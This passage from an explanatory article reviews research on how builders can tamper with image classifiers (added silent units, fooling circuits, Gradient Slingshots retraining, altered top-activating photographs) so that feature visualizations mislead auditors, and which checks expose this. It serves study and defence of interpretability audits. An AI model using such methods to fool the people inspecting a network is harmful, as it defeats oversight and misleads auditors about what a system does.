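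When every added unit outputs zero, ȳ equals y, so the predictions and all activations above the layer are unchanged. This should also hold for nearly all new photographs of the same kind. Suppose the builder measures M on the 1,281,167 training photographs. A new photograph from the same source then has at most a 1 in 1,281,168 chance of exceeding the previous maximum for a given unit. The chance that it does so for at least one of 512 units is at most 0.04%, or about 20 of the 50,000 validation photographs. Even then, the excess would usually be slight and the prediction would probably stay the same. This argument doesn't cover NINCO, whose photographs come from a different source, so the perfect agreement there is more informative.

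### Other layers and other starting images

The method also worked when Geirhos and colleagues applied it to an earlier layer of the network and to several layers at once. With several layers modified, each added block still outputs zero on photographs and so doesn't disturb the blocks above it. During a visualization of the upper layer, however, the ascent may also activate the added units in the lower one, which then change the upper layer's input. The pictures still came out nearly identical. The paper prints the same name for both layers, so it is unclear which pair they tested. The named layer is in the third of the network's four stages, so it is early only compared with the one in the main experiment.

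When the visualization started from a randomly selected photograph instead of noise, the units in the manipulated network again ended up with nearly identical images.

The silent units take over the visualization even when the run starts from a photograph. This is an advantage over the fooling circuit, which doesn't hide the original unit at first in that case. The silent units depend on how strongly the original unit responds, and a photograph only makes that activation somewhat higher at the start. The ascent then raises it beyond the natural range, and the silent units become active as they would in any other run. An auditor therefore can't avoid the manipulation by choosing a more realistic starting image.

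The evidence for all three tests is example images. Geirhos and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the networks with manipulated earlier layers, although the argument about silence applies equally to those networks.

### Does adversarial training help?

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) gave some reason to hope that adversarially trained networks would be harder to fool. Adversarial training repeatedly finds the small change to each photograph that causes the largest error, and trains the network on the altered version. The paper showed that this greatly improves feature visualization. The researchers used plain gradient ascent to maximize single units in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 networks. When the networks had ordinary training, the resulting images tended to look meaningless and often still resembled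 the starting image. When the networks were adversarially trained, the images showed recognizable features without any regularization, and the same unit produced the same kind of feature from different starting images.

Engstrom and colleagues found that the test photographs that activated each unit most strongly contained the same features as its visualization, so the visualizations and the responses to photographs seemed to agree. But nobody had tampered with these networks. The result shows that adversarial training can improve the visualizations of an unmanipulated network, not that it prevents a builder from manipulating them.

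Geirhos and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to test the idea. Under their theorems, visualizations can be more reliable when a unit's response changes only slowly with its input, and earlier work had linked that property to robustness. They used an existing ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained on images in which each pixel could change by up to 4/255 of its range.

The silent units were harder to add to this network because, for some units, the activations from photographs and optimized images overlap. Suppose a unit's activation reaches 12 on photographs but only 11 on optimized images. With b = −12, the added unit never becomes active during optimization, and the auditor sees the original visualization. Geirhos and colleagues therefore based the bias on the 99th percentile of activations from test photographs instead of the maximum. If that percentile is 8, then b = −8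 gives a Δy of 3 on the optimized image, but also a Δy of up to 4 on the most strongly activating photographs.

With this change, the layer's units again had nearly identical visualizations. Accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%, a net loss of 70 correct answers if the test covered all 50,000 validation photographs.

This understates how much the network's internal behavior changed. If the percentile was computed for each unit over photographs, 1% of photographs activate any given added unit. With 512 added units, an average photograph would activate about five. The added units are therefore no longer silent, and they affect exactly the photographs that the original units respond to most strongly, which could reorder a unit's top-activating images. The decoupling is approximate in the robust network, whereas in the ordinary ResNet-50 it was exact on every photograph that left the added units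 at zero.

The fooling circuit depends on appearance, so it can work even when activations overlap. Its classifier still reached 99.19% accuracy with the robust network.

Adversarial training is thus weak protection against a builder who can add parts to the network afterwards. It made one construction less precise and barely affected the classifier that the other construction needs. It also lowers accuracy. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Bareeva and colleagues manipulated had an accuracy of 76.13%, about 12 percentage points higher than the robust one.

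The altered network may be less robust than the original, because some photographs already sit close to the threshold of an added unit and small changes to their pixels could switch it on. This experiment didn't test that possibility. Adversarial training constrained the network before the builder added the units, and Geirhos and colleagues measured only ordinary accuracy afterwards. An auditor who measured the robustness of the finished network might notice the difference.

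### Which construction asks more of the builder?

The fooling circuit needs a classifier trained on photographs and on images from a particular visualization method. To make the silent units, the builder only has to run photographs through the network, record the maximum responses and choose weights. The builder also needs to know less about the auditor's method, only that it drives activations well beyond the natural range.

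| | Fooling circuit | Silent units |
|---|---|---|
| Network and layer | Inception-V1, last layer | ResNet-50, intermediate layer |
| What triggers the change | The image looks synthetic | The activation exceeds the natural range |
| Top-1 accuracy | Falls by 0.402 points | Unchanged |
| Identical predictions on ImageNet-V2 | 99.52% | 100% |
| Identical predictions on NINCO | 98.62% | 100% |
| Added weights | Under 30,000 for the classifier | About 2.4 million |

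The last row follows from the size of the layer. Each of its 512 filters covers 3 × 3 positions in 512 input channels, and the added convolution has the same number of weights, roughly 9% of the whole ResNet-50. The other figures come from different networks and layers, so the comparison isn't controlled. Still, one would expect the difference in accuracy, because the fooling circuit replaces a unit's whole signal when it misclassifies a photograph, while a photograph slightly above the threshold adds only a small amount to the signal.

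The silent units' main weakness is that they depend on maximization. Geirhos and colleagues point out that an auditor could increase a unit's activation only up to a chosen threshold. In the two-number example, she could record that p never exceeds 6 on photographs and stop at 6. The added filter's response would then be 6, well below 12, and she would see only the original pattern. The method of Görgün and colleagues, which matches activations to those of photographs instead of maximizing them, should avoid the added units for a similar reason.

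Making b less negative would be a poor way to get around such a defense, because the added units would then also respond to photographs, as they did in the robust network. The builder would probably need another trigger, such as the fooling circuit's classifier, which can recognize an optimized image before its activation leaves the natural range.

A close look at the architecture would reveal the silent units, just as it would reveal the fooling circuit. A second convolution is less conspicuous than a photograph detector with gates, since a ResNet already adds the outputs of parallel branches together. But anyone who compared the network with a standard ResNet-50 would find an extra layer that outputs only zeros on photographs. Bareeva and colleagues criticize both constructions because the added components, though they control the visualization very precisely, are easy for an inspector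 to detect. To pass such an inspection, a builder would have to leave the architecture unchanged and hide the manipulation in the existing weights.

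## Can retraining alone decouple a visualization, and which checks reveal it?

A builder can decouple a visualization without adding any units. Gradient Slingshots, a method from Bareeva and colleagues, trains a finished network slightly further, changing only its weights. The architecture stays standard, so an inspector who looks for extra layers or filters finds nothing. However, the picture is less exact than a fooling circuit can produce, and the network loses more accuracy.

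### A hill with the target at the top

Gradient ascent follows only the slope at the current image, so the builder needs to change the unit's response only to images between the starting noise and the chosen picture. Bareeva and colleagues reshape the activation in that region so that it rises smoothly to a peak at the chosen picture.

Let q be the Fourier coefficients of the current image and t those of the target. On the hill, the activation is

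f*(q) = C − (γ/2)‖t − q‖²,

where C is the height of the top and γ sets the steepness. The gradient is γ(t − q), which always points straight at the target. A step of size ε moves the image from q to q + εγ(t − q), and the remaining distance becomes

‖t − q_new‖ = (1 − εγ)‖t − q‖.

Each step multiplies the remaining distance by the same factor, which is 0.9 if εγ is 0.1. A coefficient that starts at 0 and has a target of 10 then moves to 1, 1.9 and 2.71. After 10 steps, 35% of the original distance remains, and after 50 steps, 0.5%.

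The hill has to cover a ball around the expected starting point, a ball around the target, and all the straight lines between the two, which Bareeva and colleagues call the tunnel. The unit should respond as before outside this region. A run that starts in the first ball never leaves the region, because each step moves along a line towards the target. The auditor's record of such a run looks normal, with the activation rising smoothly and the image settling. The record covers only images on the path, so she can't learn from it that the hill ends a short distance away.

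A lemma in the paper proves that the ascent converges to the target, but only under strict conditions. The run must start in the first ball, and the unit must follow the formula exactly throughout the region. The ascent must be plain, without the usual random shifts and rotations, and its step size must be below 1/γ. A step size of exactly 1/γ would bring the image to the target in one step, and a larger one would overshoot the target and might take the image outside the region.

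Most real visualizations break these conditions. In the ResNet-50 experiment, the nominal step size was twice the lemma's limit, although the Adam optimizer and a cap on the gradient's length change the actual steps. A trained network also matches the formula only approximately. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from experiments, while the lemma explains why it could work.

Bareeva and colleagues trained a small network to tell points in a disc from points in a ring around it. The inputs had only two dimensions, so the whole activation landscape could be seen. All the data lay within 5 units of the center. They then retrained the network to create an activation peak at a chosen point about 22 units from the center, and the activations of the training points stayed largely the same. Gradient ascent that started in a chosen zone reached that peak.

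ProxPulse, the retraining method from *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, raises a unit's activation around the target picture but doesn't connect that region to the noise where the visualization starts, so the optimization may never reach it. When Bareeva and colleagues ran ProxPulse on their ResNet-50 at two settings, the visualizations were hardly more similar to the target than before, and accuracy fell to 69.03% and 58.51%. However, they were testing a competing method, and its developers might have tuned it better.

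### What the picture costs

Retraining is meant both to give the activation the right slopes along the path and to preserve the layer's activations on photographs. A number between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the second goal. Bareeva and colleagues varied this weight while trying to turn the visualization of ResNet-50's wolf spider unit into a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. They measured similarity with CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common form and can be used to compare pictures by content. Identical pictures score 1.

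| Weight on preserving activations | Accuracy | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.13% | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 76.07% | 0.53 |
| 0.70 | 75.77% | 0.53 |
| 0.64 | 75.13% | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 71.52% | 0.72 |
| 0.40 | 66.58% | 0.66 |
| 0.20 | 21.97% | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.14% | 0.53 |

The manipulation appears suddenly as the weight is lowered. At a weight of 0.70, the network has already lost a third of a point of accuracy with no gain in similarity. At 0.64, similarity jumps to 0.69 with a loss of one point of accuracy, or about 500 of the 50,000 validation photographs. Lowering the weight to 0.50 reduces accuracy by another 3.6 points and raises similarity by only 0.03. On a second measure of visual similarity, the picture at 0.50 is slightly worse than the one at 0.64.

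Retraining too aggressively makes both the network and the visualization worse. Bareeva and colleagues suspect that drastic retraining creates other local maxima where the gradient ascent used for visualization gets stuck. They also think the network uses its existing features to encode the target image, so destroying those features destroys the image too. If so, preserving the network also helps the manipulator produce the target image.

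A similarity of 0.69 is still far from a copy. Repeated visualizations of unmanipulated units scored between 0.82 and 0.96 against one another, partly because they were all synthetic images. The manipulated picture shows the Dalmatian's eyes, the pattern of its fur and the green of the ball, but not their arrangement. It is still good enough to mislead. Before retraining, CLIP matched the visualization better to "wolf spider" (0.29) than to "dalmatian" (0.23). After retraining, it matched "dalmatian" (0.31) better than "wolf spider" (0.23).

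The manipulation also worked on classes other than the wolf spider. When Bareeva and colleagues repeated it on the network's first ten class units, the similarity to the target rose from 0.49–0.57 to 0.65–0.72.

Hiding a unit's real visualization seems to be easier than replacing it with a chosen image. Bareeva and colleagues tried to replace the visualization of a broccoli unit with sea lions on rocks in a vision transformer, which processes an image as patches instead of sliding filters over it. Accuracy fell from 76.97% to 76.06%. The new visualization matched the description of sea lions better than that of broccoli, but it was no more similar to the target photograph (0.51 before, 0.50 after). That would be enough for a builder who only wants to conceal something. They also planted a flaw in a classifier and showed that retraining could hide the responsible feature from an auditor who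 relied on visualizations.

### Bigger networks are easier to retrain

To test the effect of network size, Bareeva and colleagues trained 16 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The networks had four depths, from 11 to 19 layers, and four widths. They changed the visualization of each network's cat unit into a fish.

In the narrowest networks, this reduced accuracy by 30 to 51 points, a drop that would be easy to notice. In the widest, with eight times as many channels per layer, accuracy fell by only 2 to 5 points, and the pictures were mostly closer to the target. Deeper networks also tended to lose less accuracy, though the deepest did not always give the best picture. A larger network has more room to store a picture without disturbing what it already does.

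A network's size alone doesn't determine how closely its visualization matches the target. The CIFAR-10 networks produced nearly exact copies, while the ResNet-50 did not. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, compared with 150,528 for a ResNet-50 input. Bareeva and colleagues therefore think the result depends on the number and size of a network's filters relative to its input.

How well retraining works also depends on the target picture. The gondola unit of a smaller ResNet was retrained with a series of different targets, with everything else kept the same. Plain grey, plain pink and a sketch of a dog worked poorly, and photographs worked better. The best target was a bird on water whose outline resembled a gondola. Retraining therefore limits the choice of picture more than a fooling circuit does, since a fooling circuit can show even the *Mona Lisa*. The best choice for retraining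 is probably a photograph that resembles what the unit already detects.

### Inspecting the architecture and the weights

Architecture inspection reveals added units but not retraining, which leaves the layers, the connections and the number of weights as they were.

An auditor who had the original network could compare its weights with those of the network under audit. If a company says it uses a public ResNet-50, for example, she can download one and look for differences. But companies retrain public networks for many honest reasons, so a difference proves little. If the company trained its own network from scratch, there is no original to compare it with. Without the original, it is also hard to notice that accuracy has dropped from 76.13% to 75.13%.

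### Looking at the photographs that activate the unit

Bareeva and colleagues propose comparing the visualization with the unit's top-activating images, which would also expose a fooling circuit. Retraining aims to preserve the unit's responses to photographs, so these images should still show what the unit detects.

They tested this on two manipulated networks by comparing the 100 most activating test photographs before and after retraining. For the feature behind the planted flaw, the overlap was 0.84 on the Jaccard index, meaning the two lists shared about 91 photographs. For the wolf spider unit, it was only 0.56. In both cases, the top photographs still mostly showed what the unit had originally detected. An auditor without the original network can't calculate this overlap, but she only needs to compare the top photographs with the visualization from the network she is auditing.

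An auditor should look at more than a few of the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. After retraining, the top photograph for the wolf spider unit showed a Dalmatian, but it was the only Dalmatian among the top 100. An auditor who checked the visualization against only that photograph would have taken it as confirmation.

The Dalmatian is probably there because the top of the hill is the target picture, which is itself a photograph. The retrained unit therefore has to respond more strongly than before to at least one photograph of a Dalmatian, and it may respond more to similar ones as well. The feature in the flawed classifier changed in a similar way, with its AUROC for the category in the target picture rising from 0.50 (chance) before retraining to 0.62 afterwards. So the decoupling is incomplete, and the behavior on photographs has shifted slightly towards the false picture.

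A mismatch between photographs and visualization doesn't prove tampering. GoogLeNet's fur unit showed one even though nobody had manipulated the network. The check also can't reveal what a unit detects if the auditor's photographs include no examples of it. Bareeva and colleagues add that the check may become less reliable for inputs unlike the training data.

### Changing the photographs as well

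Retraining can also change which photographs activate a network's units most. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) did this to AlexNet, an older image classifier, in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*. They worked on all the channels of a layer at once. A single channel is too easy, since a builder can switch it off and lose only 0.2 points of accuracy.

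One version of the retraining suppressed each channel's responses to the ten photographs that activated it most. In the last convolutional layer, other photographs, usually of different things, replaced almost all of them. Another version aimed to make photographs of goldfish activate every channel most strongly. For many channels, some or all of the top ten photographs were then goldfish. The network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point in both versions.

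Retraining could produce such a result simply by making two channels swap roles. Each would then have new top photographs, but an auditor who looked at the whole layer would find both of the old sets. Nanfack and colleagues compared every original channel with all the retrained ones and found little sign of such swaps.

These units' behavior on natural input changed, although the network's output stayed the same. A unit's list of top-activating photographs depends only on how it responds to photographs, so changing the list requires changing some of those responses. The list is misleading because it shows only ten photographs out of more than a million, so it can change completely while most of the unit's behavior remains.

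Kendall's τ gives an idea of how much of the original ranking of photographs remained. It is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. In the goldfish version, τ averaged 0.654 across channels, so about 83% of pairs kept their order. When Nanfack and colleagues suppressed the original top photographs, τ averaged 0.530, or about 77% of pairs. An auditor who sampled photographs from the whole upper range of a unit's activations, instead of the top ten, would have a better chance of recognizing what the unit mostly does. Bareeva and colleagues found that broader sampling often recovered the original concept in their own manipulated networks.

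The method worked best in later layers. In the first layer, which responds to colors and edges, the content of the top photographs changed only about a sixth as much as in the fifth. Later layers depend on the first layer's signals, so a builder can't alter those signals much without damaging the whole network.

Nanfack and colleagues also tried a version that someone might plausibly have a motive to use. They took 200 units in the second-to-last layer of AlexNet whose automatically generated descriptions referred to people, and retrained the network so that men and women activated these units more equally. The photographs that most activated the units became more balanced between men and women, and for one unit the ratio of the smaller group to the larger nearly doubled. But the network's decisions remained about as unequal as before. For example, the gap between how often it recognized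 male and female baseball players fell only from 76.92 to 73.07 percentage points. An auditor who judged fairness by the photographs would therefore have greatly overestimated the improvement.

The visualizations of the AlexNet units barely changed, even though nobody had tried to protect them. One still suggested cats when most of the unit's top photographs were goldfish. An auditor who compared the visualization with the photographs would notice a mismatch, as with the wolf spider. The comparison fails only if the builder changes both so that they agree, which is what *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* proposes. Geirhos and colleagues point out that silent units could also change the top photographs if the builder set their threshold lower, for example at the 95th percentile of natural activations, but they did not test this.

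### Starting the ascent somewhere else

Gradient Slingshots requires the builder to know where the ascent begins. This is usually easy, because the standard software starts from random noise centered on zero. Repeating the visualization with fresh noise doesn't help an auditor, because every start lies in the zone the builder prepared. Over 100 repetitions, the wolf spider unit produced much the same false picture.

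A photograph, or noise with a quite different average, would lie outside that region. If the unit has kept its original slopes there, the ascent should begin to show what the unit really detects. Changing the starting point is therefore more promising against retraining than against silent units, which took over the visualization even when it started from a photograph. But Bareeva and colleagues did not try it, and the new path could still run into the prepared region. A builder who expected the check could also prepare a larger region, though the network would presumably lose more accuracy. And visualizations that start from a photograph often still look like that photograph at the end, which makes them hard to interpret.

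One experiment suggests that retraining a network to manipulate one visualization method can also affect another. Bareeva and colleagues took the vision transformer they had retrained against the Fourier method and visualized its broccoli unit with MACO, which takes a different optimization path. The result still matched sea lions better than broccoli. Switching to another popular method is therefore not a safe substitute for changing the optimization's starting point.

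### Stopping at a natural activation

Stopping the gradient ascent once the unit responds as strongly as it does to photographs should be effective against silent units but much less effective against retraining.

This follows from the formula for the hill, in which the activation at distance d from the target is (γ/2)d² below the top. If the auditor stops when the activation has made half of its climb, d² is half its starting value and d is about 71% of the starting distance. The image has moved 29% of the way to the target and none of the way to a wolf spider, so she would see a fainter version of the false picture. The builder can also choose the height of the hill, so its top need not be above the natural range. If it isn't, the auditor would never have a reason to stop.

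Early stopping doesn't help against the fooling circuit either, so it is a check for only one construction. This follows from the designs, but neither group tested it on a retrained network.

### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization is not a reliable auditing tool for anyone who did not train the network. They recommend using it for exploration but not for confirmation, and always with other methods, including photographs from the dataset. They add that even this combination may fail, citing results from Nanfack and colleagues.

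It is legitimate to use a feature visualization to form a hypothesis, as long as someone then tests it on labeled photographs. For example, the wolf spider unit's false visualization suggests that the unit detects Dalmatians. The test would refute this, since the unit still separated wolf spiders from everything else with an AUROC of 1.00. In the flawed classifier, the hidden feature had an AUROC of 1.00 for the category it detected and 0.62 for the one in its visualization.

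Such a test can reject a wrong hypothesis about what a unit detects, but the auditor has to come up with the right one herself. To find out that a unit detects wolf spiders, she has to think of testing wolf spiders. If there are a thousand labeled classes, she can test them all, but if the feature doesn't correspond to any label, she has to go back to looking at visualizations and photographs.

The expected contest between manipulation and detection resembles a pattern that Geirhos and colleagues describe in the history of interpretability. Researchers introduce a method, others show where it fails, and an improved method starts the next round. Their example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision. Many of these maps failed simple tests published in 2018, which led to work on more reliable ones. Feature visualization has already gone through part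 of this cycle. The first manipulations relied on components that an inspector could find. Bareeva and colleagues removed that weakness in a method presented at NeurIPS 2025, and they also proposed a check against it.

Both groups acknowledge that publishing a manipulation gives dishonest builders ideas. Geirhos and colleagues think secrecy would be worse, because if someone discovered the trick privately, auditors would not suspect it.

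The manipulated networks can also be used to test new visualization methods, because their builders know both the true feature and the false one. Such methods are hard to check on an ordinary network, where nobody knows for certain what a unit detects. Bareeva and colleagues used their networks this way to test whether top-activating photographs would reveal the original feature. A new method that showed a spider for the retrained wolf spider unit would pass a test that the standard method fails. Both groups have released their code, so others can repeat the exercise. However, a pass would show only that the method withstands that particular manipulation, because a builder who knew the method could retrain the network to fool it.

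## Do ordinary networks process visualizations as they process natural images?

Most people who train networks aren't trying to mislead anyone, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether an unaltered network processes visualizations differently from photographs. In a fooling circuit, photographs and optimized images reach the same unit by different paths. If something similar happens in an ordinary network, its visualizations could be a poor guide to how it processes photographs.

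The processing-similarity check compares a network's internal activity on photographs of a class with its activity on the visualization of that class. A photograph of a cat should activate units that respond to paws and other cat features, which then activate the cat unit. If the visualization of the cat unit shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units.

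### Three comparisons

The check requires knowing which photographs a unit should respond to. This is uncertain for units in the middle of a network, but a last-layer unit has a known class, so the cat unit should respond to photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues therefore visualized last-layer units, though they also compared the activations in all the layers below.

They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how similarly a layer responds to two images. It ranks the layer's activations from weakest to strongest for each image and compares the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings 0 and reversed rankings −1. Because only the order counts, the score doesn't change if a visualization activates the whole layer more strongly than a photograph does.

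Each layer gets three average correlations:

- r_same, between two photographs of the same class
- r_diff, between two photographs of different classes
- r_vis, between a photograph and the visualization of its class.

The visualization's score is then

(r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

The score is 1 if the visualization is as similar to the class's photographs as they are to one another, and 0 if it is no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are.

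As an invented example, suppose that in some layer two cat photographs correlate at 0.40 on average, and a cat photograph and an airplane photograph at 0.30. If the cat visualization correlates with cat photographs at 0.31, its score is (0.31 − 0.30)/(0.40 − 0.30) = 0.1. If the correlation were 0.38, the score would be 0.8.

Activations can be correlated even when the score is 0. In this example, a score of 0 would mean a correlation of 0.30, the same as between the activations for a cat and an airplane, which are correlated simply because both images are photographs. The score also becomes unstable when the two baselines are close together. If r_same were 0.32 instead of 0.40, an error of 0.01 in r_vis would move the score by half the scale. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers in which the baselines differed by less than 0.01.

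### The result for Inception-V1

The largest layer of Inception-V1 produces 802,816 values, and correlating two images there takes about a third of a second. The researchers estimated that comparing every pair of photographs from different classes would take about 1,800 years, so they drew ten classes at random and made ten visualizations for each. They excluded photographs that the network misclassified, and computed only every tenth same-class comparison, every hundredth different-class comparison and every fifth comparison between a photograph and a visualization.

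This is still a fair amount of data for each class. The ImageNet validation set, on which they based their estimate, has 50 photographs per class, and the network classifies about 69% of them correctly. If they used that set, each class had roughly 35 photographs and 70 comparisons with visualizations per layer. But with only ten classes, we can learn little about how much the result varies from class to class.

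The score stayed close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network's layers. In these layers, the activations for a class's visualization resembled those for the class's photographs about as little as the activations for photographs of unrelated things did. The score rose in the last third. The published curve is a seven-layer moving average, so the point where the rise begins is approximate.

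Pearson correlation and cosine similarity gave the same overall result as Spearman's correlation. Pearson correlation uses the activations themselves instead of their ranks, and cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of activations. Cosine similarity was also fast enough to compute for every pair of images in the sample, so leaving out some pairs can't explain the result.

The rise in the last third is weaker evidence of similar processing than it seems, because some agreement near the output follows from how people make visualizations. The class unit adds up the activations of the layer just below it using fixed weights, so an image can excite it strongly only by exciting units with positive weights or quieting those with negative ones. Correctly classified photographs have to do much the same.

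### From activations to paths

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images". Drawing this conclusion from the correlations requires assuming that similar activations indicate a similar path through the network.

The researchers define a path as a set of connected units that leads from the first layer to the unit under study. Rank correlation is a sensible measure of how much two such paths overlap. Suppose a layer has 100 units and each path uses 20 of them. Two unrelated paths would share about 4 units by chance, which gives a correlation of 0. The correlation is 0.5 if they share 12 units and 1 if they share all 20. In the check, however, the researchers use the activations of all the units in a layer, without first identifying which ones belong to the path.

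A unit can be active without contributing to the class. Görgün and colleagues, for example, traced an ear-detecting unit in a ResNet-50 back to an earlier layer, where one unit responded strongly to the ear and another to the background. Only the first contributed to the ear detector's activation. Many cat photographs might likewise resemble one another partly because their backgrounds are similar. A visualization with no background would then get a lower score even if the network processed the cat itself in the usual way.

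The check also compares activations position by position. The 802,816 values in the largest layer are 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions each. If one image has a cat on the left and another has it on the right, the same channels respond in different places and the correlation is low. Two photographs can differ this way too, so the same-class baseline partly corrects for it. But visualizations often repeat one motif throughout the image, which photographs rarely do. Averaging each channel over all positions before the comparison would help distinguish differences in position from differences in which channels respond. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity don't solve the problem, because they also match values one position at a time.

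The check therefore gives good evidence that visualizations and photographs produce different patterns of activation, but weaker evidence that they take different paths. Geirhos and colleagues make the same distinction when the score is high, warning that the similar activations in later layers need not result from the same paths.

### Should the early layers match at all?

A pencil drawing of a cat has none of the colors and few of the textures of a photograph, so it would probably activate the early layers quite differently, but it is still a good picture of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization can differ in low-level features. They object that the mismatch continues into layers that Olah and colleagues described as detecting parts of objects and more complex concepts.

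This result weakens explanations of how the network reaches its answer more than it weakens guesses about what the answer depends on. The visualization may still help show what the cat unit responds to, even though it excites the unit in an unusual way. But someone might also infer from it that the network recognizes a cat by first finding paws and ears and then combining them. That inference is justified only if the middle layers respond to the visualization as they do to real cats, and for most of this network they did not.

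### Unfamiliar photographs as a control

A reviewer asked whether visualizations fail the check simply because they are unlike anything the network saw in training. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with NINCO and with ImageNet-V2, on which standard networks lose roughly 10 to 15% in accuracy.

They recalculated both baselines within each of these datasets. The correlation between visualizations and ImageNet photographs stayed the same, but they now compared it with baselines from less familiar images. If unfamiliarity alone disrupted processing, the network would process two photographs of the same NINCO class very differently. In the invented example above, r_same might fall from 0.40 to 0.32. The visualization's unchanged correlation of 0.31 would then give a score of 0.5 instead of 0.1.

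Same-class photographs from both datasets resembled each other much more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that either unfamiliarity plays no role, or visualizations are much further from ordinary photographs than NINCO is.

The second possibility is quite plausible. NINCO's images show unfamiliar objects but are still photographs, and a small classifier can tell visualizations from photographs almost perfectly. The control also compares unfamiliar photographs only with one another. Two images that are unusual in the same way could excite similar units, even if both differ a lot from ordinary ImageNet photographs. A closer control would compare an ImageNet-V2 photograph with an ImageNet photograph of the same class, or use drawings of the ImageNet classes, which are synthetic but recognizable.

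Even if unfamiliarity were the whole cause, the visualizations would still have failed the check. But making them look more like photographs might then fix the problem.

### An image can pass and still mislead

Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient for reliability. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit meant to detect cows has learned to detect grass. If the unit's visualization shows a realistic cow on grass, the visualization will activate each layer much as the real photographs do. It will pass the check, but a reader will wrongly believe that the unit detects cows.

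An ordinary photograph of a cow would also pass this check. The check measures only whether the network processes an image like photographs of the class, not whether the image reveals which of its parts the unit responds to. A unit's top-activating images would pass for the same reason, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, even though the network's builders can manipulate which photographs those are.

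A faithful visualization could score worse than a misleading one. In the cow example, the faithful image would show only grass, so it would probably resemble cow photographs less than the realistic cow does.

### One network and one layer

Inception-V1 is an old network, and Geirhos and colleagues say that the results might differ for other networks. They also tested only the 2017 Fourier method. Their findings don't directly cover visualizations of hidden units, which make up most of the published examples. Hidden units have no class labels, so researchers can't use labels to choose the right photographs for comparison.

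Results may be better for units close to the input. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applied feature visualization to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a network that generates images from text by removing noise step by step. The visualizations of its early layers were clear and resembled the edge-like and color-sensitive patterns known from Inception-V1. The paper attributes this to the gradient having to pass back through only a few layers. Last-layer units may be the hardest case, because their gradient passes through the whole network.

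Results for hidden units in a ResNet-50 are not encouraging, though. Görgün and colleagues compared the responses of 90 units to their visualizations and to the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. For the Fourier method, the AUROC was 0.31, so a visualization usually activated the unit less than one of its top photographs did. Geirhos and colleagues report the opposite for their networks, where optimized images usually produced activations far beyond the natural range. Different settings could explain the disagreement, and Görgün and colleagues have a competing method.

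Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the separate processing might help to explain why people learn less from visualizations than from photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants predicted responses with 82% accuracy from visualizations and 92% from photographs. Nobody has shown that the separate processing causes this difference.

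### Starting from a photograph

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualization method run the check on it. Few seem to have done so. No one appears to have published results of the original check for MACO, VITAL or the recent methods that use image generators, though several papers report related measurements.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) contains the closest experiment. Its method starts from a photograph instead of noise and strengthens whatever excites the chosen unit. The experiment used 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 ImageNet classes and five regularization settings. For each layer, it compared each altered image with photographs of the same class, excluding the one it was made from. The reference level was the average correlation among the photographs, which corresponds to a score of 1 in the original check.

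Some of the altered images, which the paper calls "super-natural", correlated more strongly with the class's photographs than those photographs correlated with one another. Perhaps they emphasize what members of the class have in common and play down what is specific to each photograph.

This is good evidence that an optimized image can be processed much like a natural image. But an unaltered photograph would already score 1 on average, so a high score may come mostly from the photograph the method uses.

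### MACO and the vision transformers

MACO starts from noise but changes only the phases of the image's wave patterns (their positions), not their magnitudes (their strengths). Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, set all the magnitudes to their averages over natural images:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)),

where r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ the phases and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. They chose this division because people recognize objects mainly by phase.

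They fixed the magnitudes because of a problem in newer networks. They used the older Fourier method to make ten visualizations for each of the 1,000 classes of a vision transformer. These images had far more energy in high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. A transformer's early layers would therefore receive very unusual input from such an image, and the check might well turn out worse than it did for Inception-V1.

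Fel and colleagues also measured the distance between each visualization and photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. In the vision transformer, the distance was 1,817 for the Fourier method and 1,097 for MACO. The distance was also smaller for MACO in the two other networks they tested, at 1,473 compared with 1,815 in one and 1,248 compared with 1,837 in the other.

This measurement tests nearly the same thing as the processing-similarity check, but the comparison includes only visualization methods. Without the distances for photographs of the same class and of other classes, we can't tell whether 1,097 is close to natural or still far from it. MACO clearly improves on the older method, but its score on the scale from 0 to 1 is unknown.

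The more natural-looking visualizations also activated the class unit less. When Fel and colleagues removed both the random crops and the added noise from MACO, the unit's activation rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the visualizations' distance from photographs rose too, from 618 to 707. They caution that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network, and that a visualization may have to look unnatural to reveal a misleading cue the network relies on.

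### VITAL and the problem of testing what one optimized

VITAL matches activations instead of wave magnitudes. Görgün and colleagues take 50 photographs of a class and record the activations in each channel at several layers. They sort each photograph's values and average the sorted lists. Then they adjust the visualization until its sorted activations match the average.

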